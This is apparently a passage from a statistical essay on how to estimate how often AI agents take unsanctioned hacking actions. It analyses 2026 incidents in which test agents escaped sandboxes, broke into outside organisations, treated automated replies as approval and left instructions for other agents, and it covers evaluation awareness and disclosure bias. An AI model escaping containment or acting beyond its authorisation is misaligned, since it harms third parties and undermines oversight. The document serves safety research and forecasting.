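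AISI's total gives an interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. AISI attributes all the unsanctioned actions to these two models, and all of Sol's to a single run, so Mythos 5 had nine affected runs and the other five models had none.

| Runs | Affected | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 of 141,006 | 0.0043% | 0.0016% to 0.0093% |
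| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 6.6% |

Chance alone can't explain the difference between the two reviews, because the bottom of AISI's interval is more than 400 times the top of Anthropic's.

The last row uses a one-sided limit, because a count of zero can't be surprisingly high. The limit is the incident rate p at which n clean runs in a row would have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 44 runs it gives 6.8%, close to the exact 6.6%.

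That limit applies to the five models as a group. If the runs were split about equally, each model had around nine, and the exact limit for nine runs without an incident is 28%. A model with a true incident rate of 21%, the rate observed for Mythos 5, would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time. AISI's count of zero is therefore weak evidence that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

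Under the same rule, an evaluator needs about 300,000 independent clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. That is twice as many runs as Anthropic reviewed in July.

A count of zero incidents sets no upper limit on the incident rate unless the number of runs is known. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it didn't say how many runs it had scanned. A total can also include runs in which the model had no chance to fail. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no instances. Two of the models frequently refused to do the research, and those runs shouldn't count towards the total because a model can't sabotage a task it refuses to do.

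### Runs that depend on one another

The intervals above assume independent runs, but the runs weren't independent in either review. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs hit the same organisation. In that exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company, and the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Every run of the exercise had both problems, so four failures there are weaker evidence about Claude than failures in four unrelated exercises would be.

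One correction is to count incidents instead of runs. Three incidents in 141,006 runs give an interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The upper bound is about 14 times the lower bound, compared with about 6 times for six runs. The interval is still too narrow, because it groups the failures but not the clean runs. A better analysis would count distinct exercises, but the July post doesn't give their number. All three incidents came from environments built by one outside partner, Irregular, and from the same misunderstanding about internet access, so an auditor of Anthropic's procedures could reasonably count them as a single failure.

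Statisticians often express the loss of information as an effective sample size. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose AISI's 122 runs fell into groups of about ten and ρ was 0.5 (the group size and ρ are made up). The runs would then carry about as much information as 22 independent runs. At AISI's rate, the nearest whole number of incidents in 22 runs is two, which gives an interval of about 1% to 29%.

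AISI's runs were also linked in a way that this formula doesn't fully capture. One agent left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so an incident in one run could directly raise the chance of an incident in the next. AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions but says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, so it would be a mistake to divide 19 by 122 to get a rate of 16%.

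If all ten affected runs had stemmed from one, the independent count would be 1 in 122, with an interval of 0.02% to 4.5%. This assumption is extreme, since AISI describes a few connected behaviours rather than one, but it shows that dependence between runs can change the estimate as well as widen the interval around it.

The comparison between models is also less certain because the runs may not be independent. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to incidents and their 78 runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs only about 1.7% of the time. But OpenAI reports that one of Sol's two actions made use of something another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Sol's single affected run might have gone differently without that agent, and some of Mythos 5's nine may have followed from one another. The models may well differ, but the evidence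 for a difference is weaker than the 1.7% figure suggests.

### The fourth incident

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its July search, Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts of runs that also turned out to have internet access. It found them while collecting material for METR. The total rose to seven affected runs in four incidents.

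Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. Claude's behaviour in the incidents hadn't changed, and the number of affected runs had gone up. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from settings where an incident of this kind was unlikely or impossible. This is a very clear example of the reference class problem, because the same company counted nearly the same events both times.

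The wider search is still useful as a check for missed cases. If a search detects only a fraction s of incidents, the upper limit from the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n), which is twice as high when the search finds half of them. The search found all four known incidents, which suggests that it is reasonably sensitive, though by the exact method its true detection rate could be as low as 47%. The four may also have been unusually easy to find, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

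The incident counts here are Anthropic's own. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, covers a different subject, a company report from August, and is based on that report alone.

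### Whether newer models behaved better

In its July post, Anthropic noticed a pattern among the three incidents. Opus 4.7, the oldest model, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its surroundings might be real but concluded that they were simulated. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

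The warning was justified. If age made no difference and one of the three models happened to stop, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the newest. Even a hypothesis that made this pattern certain would therefore be favored by a likelihood ratio of only 3. Counting runs instead of models would make the pattern look stronger, because only one of the six runs stopped, and it was the newest model's. But that would treat four attempts on the same company as four independent tests of Opus 4.7.

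Anthropic's September experiments gave further reason to doubt the pattern. Its researchers restarted the newest model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of these replays. If it reliably stopped when it recognised a real target, the figure would have been close to 100%.

A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had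 gone offline. So whether the model stops seems to depend heavily on whether it has an approved way to do so.

Better evidence of improvement comes from tests that several models took under the same conditions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A selection effect may exaggerate this difference. Anthropic built the test around a situation in which Mythos 5 had already failed, so almost any other model might look better on it. Anthropic also reports that, on a separate test, its released models have shown a general decline in biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This is more direct evidence of a real trend at Anthropic, though for a narrower behaviour.

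In AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, by contrast, newer models completed unsanctioned attacks more often. In September 2026, AISI compared three models with the misuse filters switched off, in a simulation where no real system could be harmed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the newest, completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none.

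These percentages come from the same simulation, so they make a much fairer comparison than Anthropic's three incidents. The comparison's reliability depends on the number of runs. If AISI had made 48 runs with each model, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 and 3 attacks, and the exact confidence intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. With half as many runs, the intervals would overlap considerably.

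The simulation's automated replies may also have affected Astra in particular. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who said no might have lowered Astra's rate, but would have made no difference to the two older models, which never asked. However, Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems.

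In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures from one test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. These results are compatible with AISI's, because Astra could behave better than Sol in most settings and worse in the one that AISI simulated.

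The rates given so far for Sol are 48%, 6.3% and 2.9%. A fourth comes from AISI's study of cheating, which AISI defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Sol's rate of bad behaviour therefore depends on the task and on how bad behaviour is defined.

### Models that misjudge whether they are in a test

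Using tests to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere requires some form of exchangeability between the test cases and the cases being predicted. The usual worry is that a model will detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. METR (2026) raised this concern in a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, arguing that awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. If so, tests would understate the rate of incidents in ordinary use.

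In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. To measure this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, during the period when it was actively investigating the question, copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, and the model clearly labelled it as real in 31% of its actions.

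An obvious explanation is that the models attacked because they believed nothing was real. Anthropic largely accepted this in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September it withdrew that description, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

In one experiment, researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and edited the record to make its surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route every time only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of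 replays.

So the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, at least for Mythos 5. If the model attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, its behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use, where it would usually have no reason to believe that. If it was largely indifferent to whether its target was real, the tests would be more informative and more worrying. The experiment is some evidence of indifference, but the effect of the explicit statement shows that the indifference has limits. Anthropic also warns that replays begin partway through a run, so a model may just be continuing the harmful behaviour already in its record.

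AISI's evidence is less clear. AISI couldn't establish when its agents had understood that they were acting on the real world, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. It names the same problem as the main limitation of the September simulation, since Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. In that case, the 29.2% could be too high if Astra attacked more freely because nothing seemed to be at stake, or too low if it behaved better than it would have in the real world.

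### Which tests resemble ordinary use

In ordinary use, people seldom ask a model to break into a computer. Released models also have misuse filters, which the evaluators had switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cyber tests are unusually likely to produce incidents like these because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

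Like the probability of a catastrophe, the rate in ordinary use is a product of several stages:

P(incident) = P(risky situation) × P(model misbehaves | risky situation) × P(safeguards fail | model misbehaves)

AISI's 8.2% is an estimate of the middle term for one kind of situation. If one ordinary session in 10,000 resembles AISI's exercise and safeguards fail one time in 20, the product is about 1 in 2.4 million. If instead one session in 100 resembles it and safeguards fail half the time, the same 8.2% gives a product of about 1 in 2,400, a thousand times higher.

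There is a little evidence about the last term. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. That is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The rule of three is too rough for a sample this small and would put the limit at 100%. A different set of classifiers, which block dangerous actions when Claude works autonomously on a user's computer, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

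The middle term is also sensitive to small changes in the instructions. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Adding and moving this one-sentence reminder changed the result more than switching between Mythos 5 and its successors did in Anthropic's simulation.

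For this reason, AISI's 8.2% may not even predict AISI's own results. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later set of cyber tests entirely with the internet off, so a model, whatever its inclinations, could not reach an outside organisation unless it first broke out of the test environment.

The best match for a given forecast is a test with the same task, tools, instructions and safeguards. AISI's exercise, though small and hard to interpret, is a fairly close match for forecasts about agents doing hard security work with weak safeguards and open internet access. Neither review is a good guide to a released model that helps with office work. Anthropic's 141,006 runs look more reassuring than AISI's 122, but they are no closer to office work.

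Records of agents doing everyday work inside the companies that develop them would be a better reference class for that purpose. METR has begun to collect such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's review of agents at four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To calculate a rate, a forecaster would also need to know how many sessions those agents ran and how thoroughly anyone had searched the sessions for incidents.

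## Generalising from a few developers to the rest

Between July and September 2026, four developers confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. A forecaster who wants to know how many other developers have had the same problem has to count developers instead of runs, so Anthropic counts once whether its tests led to one break-in or seven. Her sample shrinks from more than 141,000 runs to four companies, and she can't interpret it without knowing how those four cases became known.

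### The order of disclosure and the order of events

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and it published its findings on 30 July. Meta confirmed a case on 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

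The incidents themselves happened in a different order. The table's dates for Hugging Face come from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and those for Google come from ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

| Developer | Incident | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19 July (first signs) | 21 July |
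| Anthropic | From April, plus one in January that it found later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | No date given | Probably late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's earliest case came about six months before the Hugging Face break-in, and Google's came about two months before it. The order also depends on which OpenAI incident one counts. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions that OpenAI's agents had hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Mostly, the practice of looking for such incidents spread between companies in the two months after July. Someone who dated the problem by its headlines would wrongly conclude that the problem itself began at OpenAI in July and reached three competitors in that time.

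The discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, its testing partner, what it had found. Irregular alerted Google in late July and says it told all the relevant developers at that time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder too, the public might not have heard of any of these cases that summer, although OpenAI did notice suspicious activity in its own systems.

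Some developers also kept quiet about cases they knew of. Google had known about the break-ins for about seven weeks when the Journal called, and told the newspaper that they didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and that it confirmed this only after Reuters published a story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the long-dormant site and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history.

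Two of the four developers on the list knew of a case but did not publish it until outsiders raised it. Other developers may have withheld cases that no outsider raised, and some may never have searched for any, but the sample includes neither group.

### One evaluator behind three of the cases

The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests that Irregular ran or hosted, on machines that had internet access by mistake. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In Google's case and one of Anthropic's, the fictional target shared its name with a real business.

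Three cases are much less surprising if they share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 20% chance in any given year of running tests on machines that are accidentally online. If three developers each set up their own machines, the chance that all three make the mistake is 0.2³, or 1 in 125. If all three rely on the same outside company and the same set-up, it is 1 in 5. A forecaster who treated the cases as independent would see strong evidence that such mistakes are common throughout the industry, when all three may come from a single mistake by the outside company.

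News reports differ on whether OpenAI belongs in this group. Engadget attributes all four developers' cases to Irregular's misconfiguration, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also links Irregular to incidents that OpenAI disclosed. But OpenAI describes the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in as internal, and Reuters reported that an agent in those tests reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic contrasts this with its own models, which used a connection that was already open. The Hugging Face case therefore looks like a separate failure, leaving about two independent causes among the four developers.

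The shared mistake gave models from three developers much the same opportunity, and all of them took it, so the tendency probably isn't peculiar to one company's training. To estimate how strong that tendency is, we'd need to know how many of Irregular's other customers had the same open connection but no break-in. Three break-ins among three exposed customers would be more alarming than three among ten.

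When only OpenAI and Anthropic had made disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". Later disclosures from Meta and Google doubled the number of companies to four but added little independent evidence about how often test environments fail.

### Exchangeability

Inferring from break-ins at all four of these developers that the next one has probably had one too relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the cases could be relabelled without changing any probability. Suppose a forecaster has a list of ten developers and no evidence yet. She treats them as exchangeable if she thinks any four are exactly as likely as any other four to be the only ones affected.

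Exchangeable cases needn't be independent. She can believe that all ten developers share an unknown rate, so that each affected developer she finds makes her expect more of the others to be affected. If she starts with a uniform prior on that rate and then sees k affected developers among n, the probability that the next one is affected is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Four out of four gives 5/6, or 83%. If the three cases that involve Irregular count as one observation, the tally becomes two out of two, which gives 3/4, or 75%.

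Neither figure is sound, because the developers aren't interchangeable. A forecaster who knows that a company hired Irregular should give that company a higher probability than a company that never tests its models' hacking skills. The models may differ too. Google says its model stopped in every case once it recognised a real company, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on.

A more basic problem is how the four developers entered the sample. The public heard about them because they were affected, so the result would be "four out of four" whether the true share is 40% or 100%. The formula works only if someone chooses the developers before knowing whether they were affected, and counts any that were not.

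A forecaster could make exchangeability much more plausible by assuming it only within groups of similar developers, such as those that have highly capable models and use the same outside evaluator. But each group would then contain only two or three companies, and she would face the reference class problem again in deciding which similarities matter.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians often handle groups that are similar but not identical with partial pooling, which draws each group's estimate towards a shared average. A group with plenty of data stays close to its own record, and a group with little data moves most of the way to the average. For incident rates, a common version is:

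estimate = w × (developer's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = n / (n + s)

Here n is the number of runs the developer has made, and s measures how alike the developers are. The larger s is, the more weight the average gets.

The table shows three invented developers in an industry that averages 2 incidents per 1,000 runs. The last three columns show the estimated incidents per 1,000 runs for different values of s.

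| Developer | Record | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 1,000 runs | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 in 50 runs | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| C | No runs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Developer B's clean record lowers its estimated risk only slightly, which is appropriate because the record covers only 50 runs. Developer C gets an estimate even though it has no record, which is why the method appeals to people who want to estimate the risk from companies that publish no data.

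The forecaster has to estimate s from how much the developers' rates vary, and four developers are too few for that. Even if she knew all four rates perfectly, and rates across the industry followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the industry's standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the one she observed. Since s varies roughly with the inverse square of the standard deviation, its interval would span a factor of about 43. If her best estimate of s were 1,000, the interval would run from about 70 to 3,100, and across that range the estimate for developer A would fall from 5.7 to 3.0 incidents per 1,000 runs.

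She doesn't know the four rates anyway. Anthropic published a total number of runs, but the news reports about Meta and Google don't include one, and the tests differed in their instructions and safeguards. If every developer in the pool is there because it had an incident, the pool's average will also be too high, and partial pooling will raise the estimates for other developers towards it.

### Bounds on the share of developers affected

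A forecaster can draw some conclusions without any of these assumptions if she starts from a fixed list of developers. She should use a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, so that nobody can add or drop names to suit the result. One such list is the set of companies that the Future of Life Institute grades in its AI Safety Index.

Suppose for illustration that the list has ten names, that four are the developers with confirmed break-ins, and that nothing is known about the other six. If none of the six is affected, the share is 4/10, and if all of them are, it is 10/10. In general, with N developers on the list, k known to be affected and c known to be unaffected:

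k/N ≤ share affected ≤ (N − c)/N

The share therefore lies between 40% and 100%. More disclosures would raise the lower bound, but only a credible finding that a developer is unaffected can reduce the upper bound. If outsiders thoroughly searched the records of two of the six silent companies and found nothing, the range would narrow to between 40% and 80%.

The lower bound holds for a given list of developers but changes with the list. Four affected developers are half of a list of eight and a fifth of a list of twenty. The bound also depends on what counts as an incident. In August 2026 the research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got out of a test environment. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* explains that the environment blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. The model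 looked up the test's answers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and did not hack anyone.

If the event is a model reaching the internet from a test that was meant to be sealed, and Moonshot is on the list, five of the ten developers are affected, so the share is at least 50%. If the event is a break-in at an outside organisation, the minimum stays at 40%. If it is a model escaping through a new vulnerability, OpenAI may be the only confirmed case, which would lower the minimum to 10%.

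The share of developers affected could be 100% even if bad behaviour were very rare per run, since the six runs that Anthropic found among 141,006 in July are enough to count it as affected. The share also isn't the probability of a catastrophe, since no break-in on the list came close to being one.

### A model of detection and disclosure

To get from a range to a single estimate, the forecaster has to assume something about the silent developers. Let q be the probability that an affected developer's case becomes public. If M developers are affected, she should expect about M × q public cases, so a natural estimate of the share is:

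share affected = k / (N × q)

If q is 50%, four public cases out of ten developers suggest that eight are affected, or 80%. The estimate depends heavily on q:

| Chance that an affected developer's case becomes public | Estimated share affected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% |

For any q below 40%, the formula gives more than 100%, which is impossible. In that case, more developers came forward than expected, and the estimate should be capped at 100%.

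These estimates are also less certain than they look. If q is 50%, the chance of exactly four public cases is 27% if seven or eight developers are affected, 21% if all ten are, and 6% if only four are. Four public cases are therefore fairly good evidence against only four developers being affected, but almost no evidence about whether the number is seven, eight or ten.

It helps to break q into steps. An affected developer has to learn of its case, and then either it publishes voluntarily or outsiders bring the case out:

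q = d × [v + (1 − v) × j]

Here d is the chance that the developer detects a case, v the chance that it then publishes the case voluntarily, and j the chance that journalists or researchers expose a case the developer has withheld. With d at 70%, v at 50% and j at 40%, q is 49%. If j were zero, q would be 35%. Google's place on the list shows that j isn't zero, at least for large companies that many reporters follow, though it may be much lower for obscure ones.

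A break-in is also more likely to have been made public as time passes. The break-ins at all four developers had almost certainly happened by the end of July, but someone counting public cases would have found two affected developers on 1 August and four on 1 October. If they had assumed each time that every case was already public, they would have estimated 20% and then 40% for the same ten companies over the same period.

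OpenAI's later disclosures show how long incidents can take to surface. In mid-October it added four incidents to its public list, all from June. It hadn't known about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had authorised it to use. Because recent incidents have had less time to surface, a chart of disclosed incidents by the month they happened will tend to fall towards the end even if nothing has improved.

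One way to measure q instead of guessing it is to run a second search that doesn't rely on the developers. Suppose outside researchers found break-ins at six developers, and three of the six had already published theirs. That would suggest a q of about 50%. However, the two searches have to be independent, and both will miss incidents that leave no trace outside the developer's own systems.

Some outside searches of this kind exist. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes how the research lab Transluce found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. But this work has concentrated on OpenAI, so it can help to show how many incidents are missing from OpenAI's list, but not how many other developers are affected. Researchers and reporters also have little reason to announce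 cases that are already well known, so the overlap between the two searches is easy to underestimate. And sometimes outsiders can't identify the developer. Transluce found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada that resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently attribute them.

### Candid developers and capable developers

The same facts could also be read as giving no reason to suspect the silent developers. The developers on the list may be there because they looked harder, published more or built more capable models, in which case their record would be weak evidence about the rest.

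Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have published would put OpenAI near the bottom partly because it is open about them, and would give every other company a reason not to publish theirs. In September OpenAI promised to report unauthorised actions by its models whether or not they had harmed anyone, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI also decided to publish before it had fully fixed the behaviour. None of the first six cases under this policy had significant consequences, so OpenAI would probably have published none of them if it had used Google's standard. By mid-October its list had 19 incidents.

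A forecaster can reach very different estimates for two developers with no public cases, depending on how likely each would be to find and publish a case if it were affected. If that probability is q, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that a developer with no public case is affected by 1 − q. Suppose she starts at 50%. If the developer searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds, so that q is 90%, her estimate falls to 9%. If it barely searches and q is 10%, her estimate falls only to 47%.

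Candour doesn't explain the whole list, though. Anthropic was the only one of the four whose first case became public before a victim or a journalist revealed anything. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), but The Information already had the story by then.

The argument from capability is stronger for some companies than for others. A developer whose models can't carry out a long series of steps on a computer is unlikely to have had a break-in, and one that never runs hacking tests could not have had one in a test. If all six silent companies in the example were like this, the true share would be exactly 40%. Their models might still cause trouble elsewhere, but we could infer very little about that from break-ins during tests at Google.

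On the other hand, these break-ins didn't require much skill. Anthropic's models used weak passwords and other basic techniques, and Google's guessed a password or found credentials left in public. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July while making up example tasks on random web pages. Kimi K3 is a capable model that anyone can download, and Frontier Security's researchers think it lacks the internal restraints that would stop it from cheating. Developers slightly behind the leaders may therefore have similar problems and fewer people looking for them.

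The four cases are thus a fairly good guide to other developers that give capable agents hacking tasks and rely on outside companies to keep the tests sealed, but we can infer almost nothing from them about a company that makes small translation models.

### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases of AI incidents can help fill the gaps by making cases easier to find and compare. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page, for example, lists incidents involving the company and the number of reports about each. But the database can only include what somebody has reported. A developer that gets more press attention will tend to have more entries, and the entries don't include the number of runs or users.

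The databases also cover very different events. One entry on OpenAI's page concerns the allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The OECD's automated monitor classed a service outage as an AI incident because it had disrupted people's work (*Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide*, 2026). These entries may be sensible in a general record of harm, but a forecaster who wants the share of developers whose models have broken into other companies has to remove them and check the rest one by one.

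Even then she depends on press reports, which conflict about Irregular's role at OpenAI and about where Kimi K3's escape took place. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a summary in The Straits Times, places the escape in a British government test environment, while Business Standard describes Frontier Security's own test, built on software from the UK's AI Security Institute. A carelessly compiled database could list the institute as the site of an incident it wasn't involved in.

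Other industries collect better data by requiring or encouraging people to report incidents directly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal systems gather extensive records of near-misses as well as accidents. Near-misses are especially useful for studying rare disasters because they are common enough to show how often each safeguard fails.

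AI developers already have some reporting duties, but these don't cover every case. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the German wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If Google is right that its model did no harm, a duty to report only proven harm would also have missed its case.

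A broader duty would mainly raise v, the chance that a developer publishes what it finds. With v at 100% and detection still at 70%, q would rise from 49% to 70%. If the same four of the ten listed developers were still the only ones to publish a finding, the estimated share affected would fall from 82% to 57%, because a developer's silence would be stronger evidence that it was unaffected.

But a developer has to report only what it knows, so the same law could discourage it from searching. If detection fell from 70% to 40%, q would be 40%, lower than before the law. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to search, with outsiders checking how well developers search. Developers should also have to report when they find nothing, and how many runs they examined. Those reports would supply the data on unaffected developers and the totals that both the upper bound and partial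 pooling need.

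## Surveys and forecasting panels

Test records and disclosures show that AI models sometimes misbehave, but they can't show how likely such behaviour is to end in a catastrophe for humanity. Most published estimates of that probability come from asking people and, recently, AI models. In 2026 the answers ranged from 0.3% to 80%.

### What each survey asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a round of questions about catastrophes, asked in May and June 2026. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to four AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*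 (2026) gives the figures from both the panel and the models.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the sample and gives the main numbers.

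The news organisations Cybernews and Svenska Dagbladet each ran a smaller survey. The Romanian site Playtech describes the first in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and the Swedish news service Omni describes the second in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Who answered | How they came to take part | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
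| LEAP | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Experts from several fields, May–June 2026 | Members of a standing panel | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | Top scores on a capability index, one model per family | Medians 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
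| AI Impacts | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Emails to 19,874 addresses of authors at six leading venues | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Cybernews | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity | Five years | 103 researchers, 1–9 October 2026 | Online survey of people who had worked on AI papers, including preprints | 30.4% "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" |
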